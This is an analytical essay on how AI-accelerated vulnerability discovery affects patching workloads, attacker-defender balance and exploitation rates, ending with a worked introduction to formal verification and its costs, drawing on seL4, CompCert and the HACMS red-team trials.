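Even a low failure rate matters when an update contains hundreds of fixes. Oracle's July update had 1,449. If Oracle withdrew fixes at the same rate as the Defense Factory, it would withdraw about eight of these. A company that installed the whole update at once might struggle to work out which fix had broken its systems.

This risk looked urgent after outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency between 11 and 17 November 2026. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also grounded flights across the United States. According to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

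The US director of national intelligence attributed one of the outages, at the NSA, to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. So there is good evidence that hurried patching can bring down an important system, but not that it caused the whole series of outages.

Waiting to install an update is also risky. Lbath and colleagues note that Mythos Preview could turn a public patch for a browser into a working exploit within hours. An organisation that tests an update for a month may avoid an outage but stay open to attack, and how long it should test depends on what the system does. A hospital might reasonably install a browser update the same day and test an update to its patient monitors for weeks. AI can speed up the testing, but someone who knows the hospital has to decide whether an outage or an attack would be worse.

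### Decisions left to people

Triage involves similar decisions. VulnCheck says maintainers can answer questions such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty component and whether the flaw falls within the project's threat model. An AI model can often work out the first from the code, but the second is harder to answer if the project has never written down its threat model.

Compatibility raises the same difficulty for repairs. The picture viewer could deal with a 300-byte comment by rejecting the file, cutting the comment short or setting aside more memory. All three can be secure. But if a newspaper has thousands of archived pictures with long captions, rejecting the files would make its archive unreadable, and cutting the comments short would lose text. A model could search public code for programs that depend on the old behaviour, but it can't see private archives, and the maintainers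 may have to choose whose work to break.

Someone must also take responsibility for the release. TNW (2026) reports that a person has to review and approve every Claude Security patch before it is used. This review is partly a technical safeguard, but it also settles who answers to users if the patch fails. The responsibility is also increasingly legal. Duties to report vulnerabilities under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026.

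These decisions take less time than doing all the work by hand, so AI can reduce the hours per report, but not close to zero. The team in the opening example had 24 hours a week and needed six for each report. If AI cut that to two, the team could handle twelve reports a week instead of four. It would keep up with the ten it was receiving, but it would fall behind again if the same tools raised that number to thirteen.

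## How many flaws remain, and how many are used in attacks

Whether the flood of reports will last depends on premise 4, that software has many findable flaws and constantly gains new ones. Whether a backlog is dangerous depends on premise 5, that attackers have the same tools as defenders.

### Does searching use up the flaws?

Researchers argued about this long before AI could find vulnerabilities. In 2004, Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* questioned whether finding and publishing flaws made anyone safer. When a researcher publishes a flaw and its fix, attackers learn about it too, and many users are slow to install the fix. An unpublished flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it independently.

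Let *p* be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw. Publishing leads to a certain amount of damage from public attacks. Keeping quiet leads, with probability *p*, to that same damage later plus whatever attackers do in secret first. So publishing reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage.

Suppose, with invented figures, that public attacks would cost $100,000 and secret ones another $50,000. Publishing then pays only if *p* is above two-thirds.

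*p* is high in a program with few flaws, because the next person to search will probably find the same ones, and close to zero in a program with an enormous number. To see whether the supply of flaws was shrinking, Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities to check whether discoveries slowed as software aged. There was no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Even under assumptions that favoured a decline, finding half the flaws would have taken about two and a half years, and the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

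But failing to find a trend is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially with only 39 to 111 flaws per program. Rescorla also had no measure of how hard people were searching. If more people joined the search every year, a steady number of discoveries could mean that flaws were getting harder to find.

Daily duplicate reports on the Linux security list suggest that AI raises *p*, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw, which weakens the argument for keeping quiet. But AI also makes publishing riskier, since a model can turn a patch into a working exploit within hours. Rescorla limited the argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and acknowledged that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

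In 2006, Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* with better data on one system, OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long made security a priority, so if searching for flaws didn't help there, it probably didn't help anywhere. Rescorla's index often left out old versions that a flaw affected, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead went through OpenBSD's change history to find when each flaw had entered the code.

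Ozment and Schechter found 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, of which 87 were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of all the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42. So searching did reduce the number left, but slowly, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws. The researchers couldn't measure how much effort went into searching, so some of the fall might reflect a loss of interest in old code.

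A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports them. It covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox, up to 2020. Both became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

In 2026, Anthropic's search of OpenBSD produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. That flaw must have been in the code for nearly all of Ozment and Schechter's study, and people missed it for two more decades. The estimate of 42 remaining flaws covered the kind that people were finding at the time, so it could not include flaws that only a new method would make practical to find.

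### Why each new flaw costs more

As people keep fuzzing programs, new flaws become harder to find. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs and calculated what they would have found with more machines. Twice as many machines would find the same flaws in half the time, but finding additional flaws in the same time would take exponentially more machines.

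They imagine that Google has stopped finding new bugs after a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines. It switches to 2.5 million machines and finds five more critical bugs in the next month. At that rate, each new bug takes about two and a half times as many machines as the one before. Once Google has fixed the five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. A defender who searches first can therefore greatly increase the number of machines an attacker needs.

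This law holds only for a given fuzzer. A language model that reasons about a compression method, as Claude did with CGIF, can use little computing power to find a flaw that a fuzzer would need an impractical number of machines to find. A better model may then easily find flaws that were impractical for its predecessor to find. The security company Aisle says in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that bugs are finite but nowhere near running out, because each new model can find more of them. Aisle sells AI-based security, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but Anthropic's repeated tests on the same 1,000 repositories support it, since Mythos Preview caused far more serious crashes than earlier models had.

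The supply of flaws that AI can find could still run low if models stopped improving. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that AI discoveries will level off within a few years, as discoveries from fuzzing did. There is little sign of this at curl so far. In April, Stenberg expected the project to publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by November it had confirmed 81.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises the more pessimistic possibility that vulnerabilities might be "dense" in the mathematical sense, like fractions, which always have another between any two. But if the next flaw would cost an attacker $10 million to find, it hardly matters to most projects whether there are ten more or infinitely many.

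### New flaws from AI-written code

Even a perfect search of today's code would miss the flaws that developers add later. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities came from code that developers had added or changed during the study period. Stenberg says curl's developers keep adding flaws when they fix bugs and write new features.

AI coding tools are adding new vulnerabilities. Researchers at Georgia Tech run the Vibe Security Radar, which tracks CVEs they can attribute directly to these tools. They counted more such CVEs in March 2026 than in all of 2025, according to RedMonk's *AI Slop & the Vulnerability Treadmill* (2026).

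This doesn't show that AI writes worse code than people do. Programmers were probably using the tools for much more code by March, and the count can only include cases that someone can trace to a tool. To compare AI with human programmers, researchers would need the number of flaws per thousand lines from each. For estimating how many flaws remain, though, the total matters more than the rate. A tool that makes half as many mistakes per line still adds more flaws if it leads people to write three times as much code.

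The CVE catalogue also misses many of these flaws. In its mid-year forecast, reported by Help Net Security, FIRST warns that AI assistants now produce throwaway applications on demand, with flaws that never get a CVE number. A shop might have an assistant build a small booking page that no outside researcher would ever look at.

AI can help maintainers fix flaws faster without reducing the number that remain, if it also adds new flaws faster. Suppose a project adds 20 flaws a year, and its maintainers find and fix a quarter of the existing flaws each year. The total settles at 80, because a quarter of 80 is 20. If AI helps the maintainers fix half the flaws each year instead, the total falls to 40. But if AI coding tools also double the number of new flaws to 40 a year, it goes back up to 80. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes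 a similar balance, in which the bugs in each round of new code offset the fixes to the last.

So premise 4 is mostly right. Searching can reduce the number of flaws, as it did in OpenBSD and Firefox, but it won't eliminate them while programmers keep adding code and each new model finds flaws that the last one missed.

### Anderson's attacker and defender

A large number of flaws favours the attacker, who needs only one that the defender has missed. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates this with a numerical example. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian's job is to find the flaws before Paddy does. The computer runs Windows 2000, which in the example has a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find.

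If a flaw takes *M* hours to find on average, each hour of searching has a 1/*M* chance of finding it. The chance of missing it for *T* hours in a row is then about exp(−*T*/*M*), so the chance of having found it is

1 − exp(−*T*/*M*).

Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. His chance of finding any particular bug is one in a million, but there are a million bugs, so he should find about one. Brian has dozens of PhDs and the benefit of 10 million hours of testing a year. His chance of finding any particular bug is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%, so he finds about 10,000 bugs. (Anderson gives 10% and 100,000, which are ten times too high for the other figures in the example.)

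Brian has probably missed Paddy's bug (a 99% chance), even though he has done 10,000 times as much work. To have a 90% chance of finding it, he would need to search for 2.3 billion hours, which would take 230 years.

Most bugs are no use to an attacker, so Anderson considers the case where only 1% are security-critical. Paddy, the attacker, would then need a hundred helpers or a grey market where he could swap information. His task would be harder, but it would still take only about a hundredth of the effort that Brian, the defender, puts in.

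### When both sides search a hundred times more

Suppose AI multiplies both men's searching by the same amount. Paddy finds more bugs, but Brian is more likely to have found each of them already:

| Searching multiplied by | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Chance that Brian has found each one | Bugs only Paddy knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
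| 500 | 500 | 99.3% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

With 100 times as much searching on both sides, Paddy has 37 secret bugs instead of one, which is his best result. Brian has now searched for a billion hours, the average time it takes to find a given bug. If both sides search for longer, Paddy's total falls because Brian finds Paddy's secret bugs faster than Paddy finds new ones. At about 650 times the original effort, Paddy is back to one secret bug, and beyond that he is worse off than when he started.

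Garfinkel and Dafoe reach the same conclusion with a slightly different model in *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019). When both sides search more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. They expect automated discovery to favour defence decisively if it ever lets defenders find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

Who gets the better tools first matters a great deal. If Paddy alone searched 100 times more, he would have 99 secret bugs. If Brian alone did, Paddy would have a 37% chance of having at least one. Anthropic gave its partners this kind of head start by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. A head start helps organisations less if they are slow to protect themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers the balance between attackers and defenders for these "trailing-edge" organisations.

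The example assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. In real software, some flaws are obvious and others are almost impossible to spot, which makes the result less dramatic. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson shows that after *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance of hitting a remaining flaw in the next hour is roughly proportional to 1/*t*. If both sides search 100 times more, the attacker makes 100 times as many attempts, but each is a hundredth as likely to succeed, so the attacker's overall chance of finding a flaw stays about the same.

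However, getting to that point could be dangerous. Defenders did most of their past testing with weaker tools, so a new model immediately makes the remaining flaws easier to find. Attackers have an advantage until defenders search the old code again with the new model and fix what they find.

Both of Anderson's models also assume that a bug is fixed once it is found. At the hundredfold level, Brian has found 63 of Paddy's 100 bugs. If maintainers had patched only 12% of the bugs he reported, the share for Anthropic's reports in November, about eight of the 63 would be fixed and Paddy could still use about 92. Anderson anticipated this problem in 2001, joking that Brian would send so many bug reports that Microsoft would start blocking his emails.

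Anderson suggests that one change, such as a better compiler, might remove a large group of flaws at once. Developers might also make the security-critical part of a system small enough that they could find all its bugs, though Anderson thought commercial pressure would prevent this.

### When attackers and defenders use similar models

The calculations also assume that the two searches are independent, meaning that Brian is no more or less likely to find a bug if Paddy has found it. A security engineer objected to this assumption in a 2004 mailing-list discussion, saying that long experience suggested different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was still open and needed more study.

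Figures from before language models suggest that attackers and defenders had few bugs in common. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model, presented by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which the overlap was 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. The latter is close to the 1% in Anderson's example.

AI has probably increased the overlap, since many people now search with the same few models. Stenberg says curl gets duplicate reports so similar in their details that people could not have written them independently. According to RedMonk, the software company Screenly received 331 reports in less than six months and confirmed 39 as vulnerabilities. A huge proportion of the reports were duplicates. It would be much more useful to know how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws with AI, but nobody seems to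 have measured that.

Suppose Brian's copy of the same model is certain to find half of Paddy's bugs. With 100 times as much searching, Paddy would have about 18 secret bugs instead of 37. If this overlap were 90%, he would have about four. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise find that overlap helps the defender.

But overlap helps only if Brian's bugs get fixed. If a widely used model found a flaw that is still waiting in a maintainer's queue, an attacker with the same model is likely to find it too. In Rescorla's terms, *p* is high, so fixing the flaw is more valuable and it is riskier to leave the report unread.

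### Fourteen exploited flaws out of 1,061

These models predict how many flaws attackers could find, but attackers may not use them all. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that VulnCheck tied to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The rate for all vulnerabilities in the period was about the same. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings by then, but only 126 had become published CVEs, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on one of them.

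With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. It will also rise as attackers exploit more of these flaws, because those published in June had been public for at most a month.

In mid-November 2026, when the year's CVE total had passed 100,000, the technology site Clubic reported that attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4% of vulnerabilities. But even if that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 670 of 2025's CVEs and about 1,400 of the first 100,000 from 2026.

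Evidence from earlier in the year was more reassuring. Attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck says this early exploitation held steady while the number of CVEs grew. FIRST said in June that teams patching live systems could expect a steady workload for the rest of 2026. Much of the year's increase in CVEs came after both reports, so their findings may no longer hold.

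Among the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Joos (2026) writes in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that half of all flaws are now attacked within 80 days, but the 80-day median covers only those that were exploited.

The data don't clearly show that AI has made attackers a third faster. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, but it should have risen if attackers were getting faster in general. A sharp rise in new CVEs could also lower the median by itself, because more of the flaws available to attackers would be recent.

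### Why most flaws may never matter

Garrity, who did VulnCheck's count, thinks frontier models are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Aspen Digital, which looks for reductions in threats, vulnerabilities and their consequences, also suggests defenders may be gaining momentum, especially in software security.

One reason is that turning a flaw into a working attack takes much more work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point to the prices that brokers pay for exploits. In 2024 one broker offered $5–7 million for a way into an iPhone. Buyers at that price want something that works reliably and undetected on current phones, which may take several flaws and a lot of engineering. AI could reduce the cost of finding the flaws much more than it reduces the other costs.

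Attackers also have other ways in, such as buying an employee's password, so they may not need a new flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, abusing login details in 22% and phishing in 16%. Mandiant's 2025 figures put exploits higher, at 33% of the cases where it could identify how the attacker got in.

### Why a few flaws may be enough

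The opposing argument is that 1.4% is a lot when there are so many flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that every step along a path has to work, but the attacker needs only one path to succeed, while defenders have to consider every path.

Suppose a company's software has 50 unpatched vulnerabilities, each with a 1.4% chance that attackers somewhere will exploit it. If those chances are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. This isn't the company's chance of a breach, because the attackers may choose other targets or fail at a later step. But it shows how a company can be at serious risk even though nearly all of its flaws are harmless in practice.

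VulnCheck's figures also cover only vulnerabilities that already have a CVE, so we can learn little from them about the flaws in maintainers' queues. An attacker has to find a flaw independently to exploit it while it is still private. Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers used before a fix was available. That is far fewer than the 47,801 CVEs published that year, but 48% of the 90 were in technology that businesses use, where one break-in can expose a lot of data.

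By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 4,458 reports for which it knew of no patch. If attackers eventually exploited 1.4% of them, that would be about 62 flaws. The real number could be much lower, because some reports are duplicates or ordinary bugs and maintainers have quietly fixed others. It could be higher if attackers are searching the same code with similar models.

Maintainers can't tell in advance which 62 those would be, but they can get some guidance from past attacks. VulnCheck recorded nearly 500 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Of these, 163 were in content management systems, which run websites, and 68 were in devices at the edge of a network, which outsiders can reach directly.

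## What formal verification proves, and what it used to cost

Maintainers can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will use, so it would help to rule out a whole kind of flaw at once. According to Premise 6, a checked proof does this without anyone reviewing flaws one by one. That is right in principle, and the picture viewer is a small enough example to show why.

### A proof about the picture viewer

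This version of the viewer copies the comment one byte at a time, after a check that rejects bad lengths:

```
char comment[256];
int n = read_length(file);
if (n < 0 || n > 256) return;      // reject the file
int i = 0;
while (i != n) {                   // stop after n bytes
    comment[i] = next_byte(file);
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The positions in the buffer are numbered 0 to 255, so the proof must show that `i` is between 0 and 255 whenever the program writes to `comment[i]`.

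The loop's contract has a precondition, 0 ≤ n ≤ 256, which must be true before the loop starts, and a postcondition, i = n, which must be true when it ends. The postcondition means that the loop has copied exactly n bytes. Computer scientists write such a contract as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

Nobody can follow every pass through the loop separately, because n varies from file to file. The proof instead needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Here it is 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 256. That leaves five conditions to check:

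1. If the program gets past the check on n, then 0 ≤ n ≤ 256.
2. If 0 ≤ n ≤ 256 and i = 0, then 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 256, so the invariant is true at the start.
3. If the invariant is true and i ≠ n, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 255, so the write stays inside the buffer.
4. If the invariant is true and i ≠ n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n ≤ 256, so the invariant is still true after the pass.
5. If the invariant is true and the loop has stopped, then i = n.

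The third condition matters most. Since i is at most n but not equal to it, i is less than n, and since n is at most 256, i is at most 255. The fourth condition follows in the same way, and the others follow directly.

Without the check on n, the first condition becomes "every whole number n satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ 256", which is false for the doctored picture's 4,000. If the program checks only the upper limit, the condition becomes "if n ≤ 256, then 0 ≤ n ≤ 256", which is false for −1. (The loop would count up from 0, never meet −1, and run off the end of the buffer.)

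The flawed version would still fail verification under a looser contract. If the precondition allowed any n from 0 upwards, the invariant would be only 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The third condition would then fail when n is 4,000 and i is 256, the index at which the first byte lands outside the buffer.

The five conditions cover all 4.3 billion values that a 32-bit n can take, whatever else is in the file. They don't prove that the loop ends, but that takes only one more step. The difference n − i starts at zero or above and falls by one on each pass until it reaches zero.

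Proofs about large programs use the same method with much harder invariants. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. One of its theorems, explained in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that if the kernel's memory contains no references to objects that no longer exist, there will still be none after the kernel swaps two programs' access rights. The whole proof needed more than 150 invariants, according to Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) in *seL4*. Many covered the entire kernel, since any function might disturb a list that another function relies on.

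### Memory safety, correctness and confidentiality

Functional correctness is a stronger property than memory safety. It means that a program does what its specification describes. For the viewer, the postcondition would also require each byte in the buffer to match the corresponding byte of the photographer's comment. A viewer that filled every comment with blanks, or ignored comments as the bad repair did, could be proved memory-safe but not functionally correct.

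Klein and colleagues proved functional correctness for the seL4 kernel, meaning that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows. As long as the compiler, the hardware and a few other unproved parts work as the researchers assumed, the kernel therefore never crashes or loops forever, and no program can attack it with a buffer overflow.

A program that meets its specification can still leak secrets. Suppose the viewer's specification requires a 40-byte comment to fill the first 40 bytes of the buffer but doesn't restrict the other 216. A viewer that left part of the previous picture's caption in those bytes would meet the specification, but it would reveal that text if it then uploaded the whole buffer.

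Researchers prove confidentiality by comparing two runs that differ only in the secret and showing that an outsider would see the same thing in both. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that this took 40.7 person-months for seL4. Nearly half of that went on rewriting the specification to remove open choices that other programs could see, and updating the existing proofs to match. Proving integrity, which means that programs can't change data without permission, took only 7.4 person-months. The team could prove it about the simpler specification, and the correctness proof extended the result to the C code.

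### From automatic checkers to proof assistants

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the tools that prove the most also take the most work. Sound static analysers are among the easiest to use. "Sound" means that if the tool reports no flaw of a certain kind, there is none, though it may raise false alarms. The paper's example is Facebook's Infer, which took less than ten minutes to check a change to the company's apps, but proved only that the code never followed an empty pointer and never failed to release resources such as memory.

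In languages such as Dafny, the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants as well as the code. Verus works the same way for Rust, and SPARK for a subset of the language Ada. The tool works out conditions like the five above and passes them to a solver, a program that checks logical formulas automatically. A solver could check the viewer's five in a moment. When it can't decide whether a condition is true, the condition may be false or just too hard for the solver, and the programmer has to work out which and perhaps add intermediate steps.

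Solvers have become much faster. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment that compared solvers on the same computer. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, and the best from 2011 took about 40 seconds.

Proof assistants, such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), can handle almost any property that someone can state mathematically. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The assistant shows the goals that remain to be proved, and the user enters a command called a tactic, for instance to simplify a goal or split it into cases. Each tactic replaces a goal with easier ones or proves it, and the proof is finished when no goals are left. Until AI models could help, writing these proofs required a specialist, often with a PhD. Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit at programs of around 100,000 lines.

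### Why nobody has to read the proof

The research group Trustworthy Systems, which produced the 2009 proof of seL4, estimates that the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. No reviewer could check that much logic by eye.

A small program called a proof checker does it instead. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of logical rules. Suppose a proof of the viewer's third condition left out the fact that i ≠ n. It would then establish only that i is at most 256. No rule derives "i is at most 255" from that, so the checker would reject the proof, whoever wrote it.

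Klein and colleagues point out that Isabelle can also export its proofs for a separate, simpler checker. Users of Dafny, Verus and SPARK normally accept the solver's answer without a separate check, and a solver is a much larger program than a proof checker.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee that software works as intended. It includes the proof checker, the assumptions about the hardware, any unproved code and the specification. About 1,200 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C, mostly for starting up the machine, were outside the original proof. The seL4 project still runs ordinary tests, partly to check code like this.

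Many projects can share a checker and a hardware model, but each program needs its own specification, and a person has to judge whether it describes what users want. Judging the specification is much less work than reading the proof. The abstract specification of seL4 was 4,900 lines long and took about four person-months to write. At 150 hours a month, that is about 600 hours, enough time to judge 100 findings at six hours each. The overstretched team in the opening example received that many findings in ten weeks.

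This comparison leaves out the work of proving that the program meets the specification, and of updating the specification whenever the program is meant to do something new. Misjudging a finding also leaves just one flaw in place, while a mistake in the specification can undermine every proof based on it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 might seem to make all of this impossible. It implies that no program can examine any other program and always decide correctly whether it will behave in a certain way. (The exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.)

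Suppose someone had a perfect checker for memory safety. They could take any program written in a memory-safe language and add a final step that writes past the end of a buffer. The new program would break memory safety only if the original finished, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the original finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case, so a perfect checker can't exist.

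Any automatic tool must therefore miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or sometimes fail to give an answer. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but trying every case is still impractical. The comment buffer alone can hold 2²⁰⁴⁸ different contents.

Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, as the five conditions showed for the viewer. The theorem also doesn't limit a proof checker, which only has to follow a finished proof. A tool can also reject any program that it can't prove safe and leave the programmer to rewrite it. Rust's compiler does this, so it rejects some safe programs.

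So nobody will build a tool that automatically verifies all existing software, but whether people or AI can verify most of the software that matters depends mainly on cost. A program can be written so that its safety depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics, but ordinary software, such as a picture viewer, doesn't need to be written that way.

### Twenty person-years for one small kernel

The operating-system kernels seL4 and CertiKOS and the C compiler CompCert became the standard examples of how much work full verification takes. The last column of the table includes the time spent writing each program as well as proving it correct.

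| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification and proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | about 23 |
| seL4, by 2014 | about 10,000 | 480,000 | about 31 |
| CompCert, 2011 | counted with the proof | 50,000 | 4 |
| CompCert, 2018 | counted with the proof | 100,000 | 6 |
| CertiKOS, early version | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| CertiKOS, multiprocessor version | 6,500 | nearly 200,000 | about 4 |

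The CompCert figures come from Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) and the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. Fisher and colleagues give the figures for the early CertiKOS, and Ahn and colleagues give the proof size for the later version. Projects count lines and working time differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Kleppmann calculates that each line of the kernel required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. At that rate, proving a million-line program correct would take about 2,300 person-years. The work would probably grow faster than the program's size, because a larger program has more parts that can interfere with one another.

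Very few people could do formal verification. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people can write proofs like seL4's.

seL4 was inexpensive for software that must not fail. Klein and colleagues put the cost of building and proving it at $362 per line, and expected that a team repeating the work with the existing tools could do it for $127. An industry rule of thumb for a demanding security certification, which gives less assurance than a proof, was $1,000 per line. The verified kernel was also nearly as fast as a similar unverified one. Passing a message between programs, the kernel's most important operation, took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 in the unverified kernel.

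CompCert needed far less work than seL4, although both are good enough for practical use. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, it is easy to state what a compiler should do, since the program it produces must behave as the source code allows, but no such short statement exists for a kernel. Second, a compiler works in stages that Leroy could prove correct separately, whereas the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

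Changing a verified program also takes more work. When the seL4 team added a simple feature that took a day to write, updating the proof took less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many of the invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A project like curl, which releases new features several times a year, would risk a repair like that with every release.

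Most of the software in maintainers' queues is also harder to verify because it is already written. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying finished code. It is easier to write the program and the proof together, because the programmers can choose designs that are simple to prove and still remember what each part is for.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

The work of proving a program correct exposes mistakes that the finished proof then rules out. Testing and early use of the seL4 kernel had uncovered 16 defects in its C code before Klein and colleagues began the main proof of that code. Work on the proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

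Better evidence comes from outsiders who try to break a finished system. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) did this to C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. A faulty compiler can put a security flaw into a program whose source code has none.

Each program that Csmith generates has only one correct result, so the researchers compiled it with several compilers, ran each version and compared the output. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

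Most of the bugs were in GCC and LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. A compiler's front end reads the source code, its middle end makes the program faster, and its back end produces instructions for a particular processor.

| Where the bug was | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end | 49 | 75 |
| Back end | 17 | 74 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

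Csmith also found six errors in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in a part of the front end that Leroy had not verified. In one, CompCert got the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong, apparently because it treated −1 as a very large positive number, much as C's copying functions would in the viewer. Two more bugs arose because the description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. In those cases, the next program in the chain rejected the resulting code.

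But the researchers found none of the middle-end bugs that they had found in every other compiler they tested. After the developers fixed the front end and verified more of it, Csmith could find no wrong code, despite about six years of processor time.

CompCert's simplicity may explain some of this. It does less to speed up programs than GCC, and only 4 of GCC's 79 bugs appeared with optimisations turned off. The comparison within CompCert is more convincing because the same project produced both the proved and unproved parts. The unproved front end had six wrong-code errors, while the proved stages had only the two that came from the faulty description of the processor.

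Later tests of CompCert show that a proof's guarantee depends on the exact wording of its theorem. A comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* describes cases where newer versions of CompCert stopped with an internal error. This is a real problem for users whose programs won't compile, but it doesn't contradict Leroy's proof, which covers only the programs that CompCert succeeds in compiling.

### Hackers against a verified helicopter

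DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, tested verified software against human attackers. A red team of professional hackers tried to break into several vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt their software. The team had the source code and six weeks for each attempt. On the first try, according to Fisher and colleagues, the team took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed the operator's computer.

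The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the new software was memory-safe and that it ignored any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the quadcopter, because otherwise a quadcopter that ignored all messages would have counted as secure. The red team spent another six weeks on it and failed to break in.

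For the next trial, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. The verified kernel, about 10,000 lines of code, separated the critical software from a section running ordinary Linux, which is far larger and unverified. This time the red team started with full control of the Linux section. On the quadcopter, they destroyed the camera software in mid-flight, but the kernel kept them from getting out of their section or disturbing the flight. DARPA reports that they also failed on the Little Bird, with two test pilots aboard.

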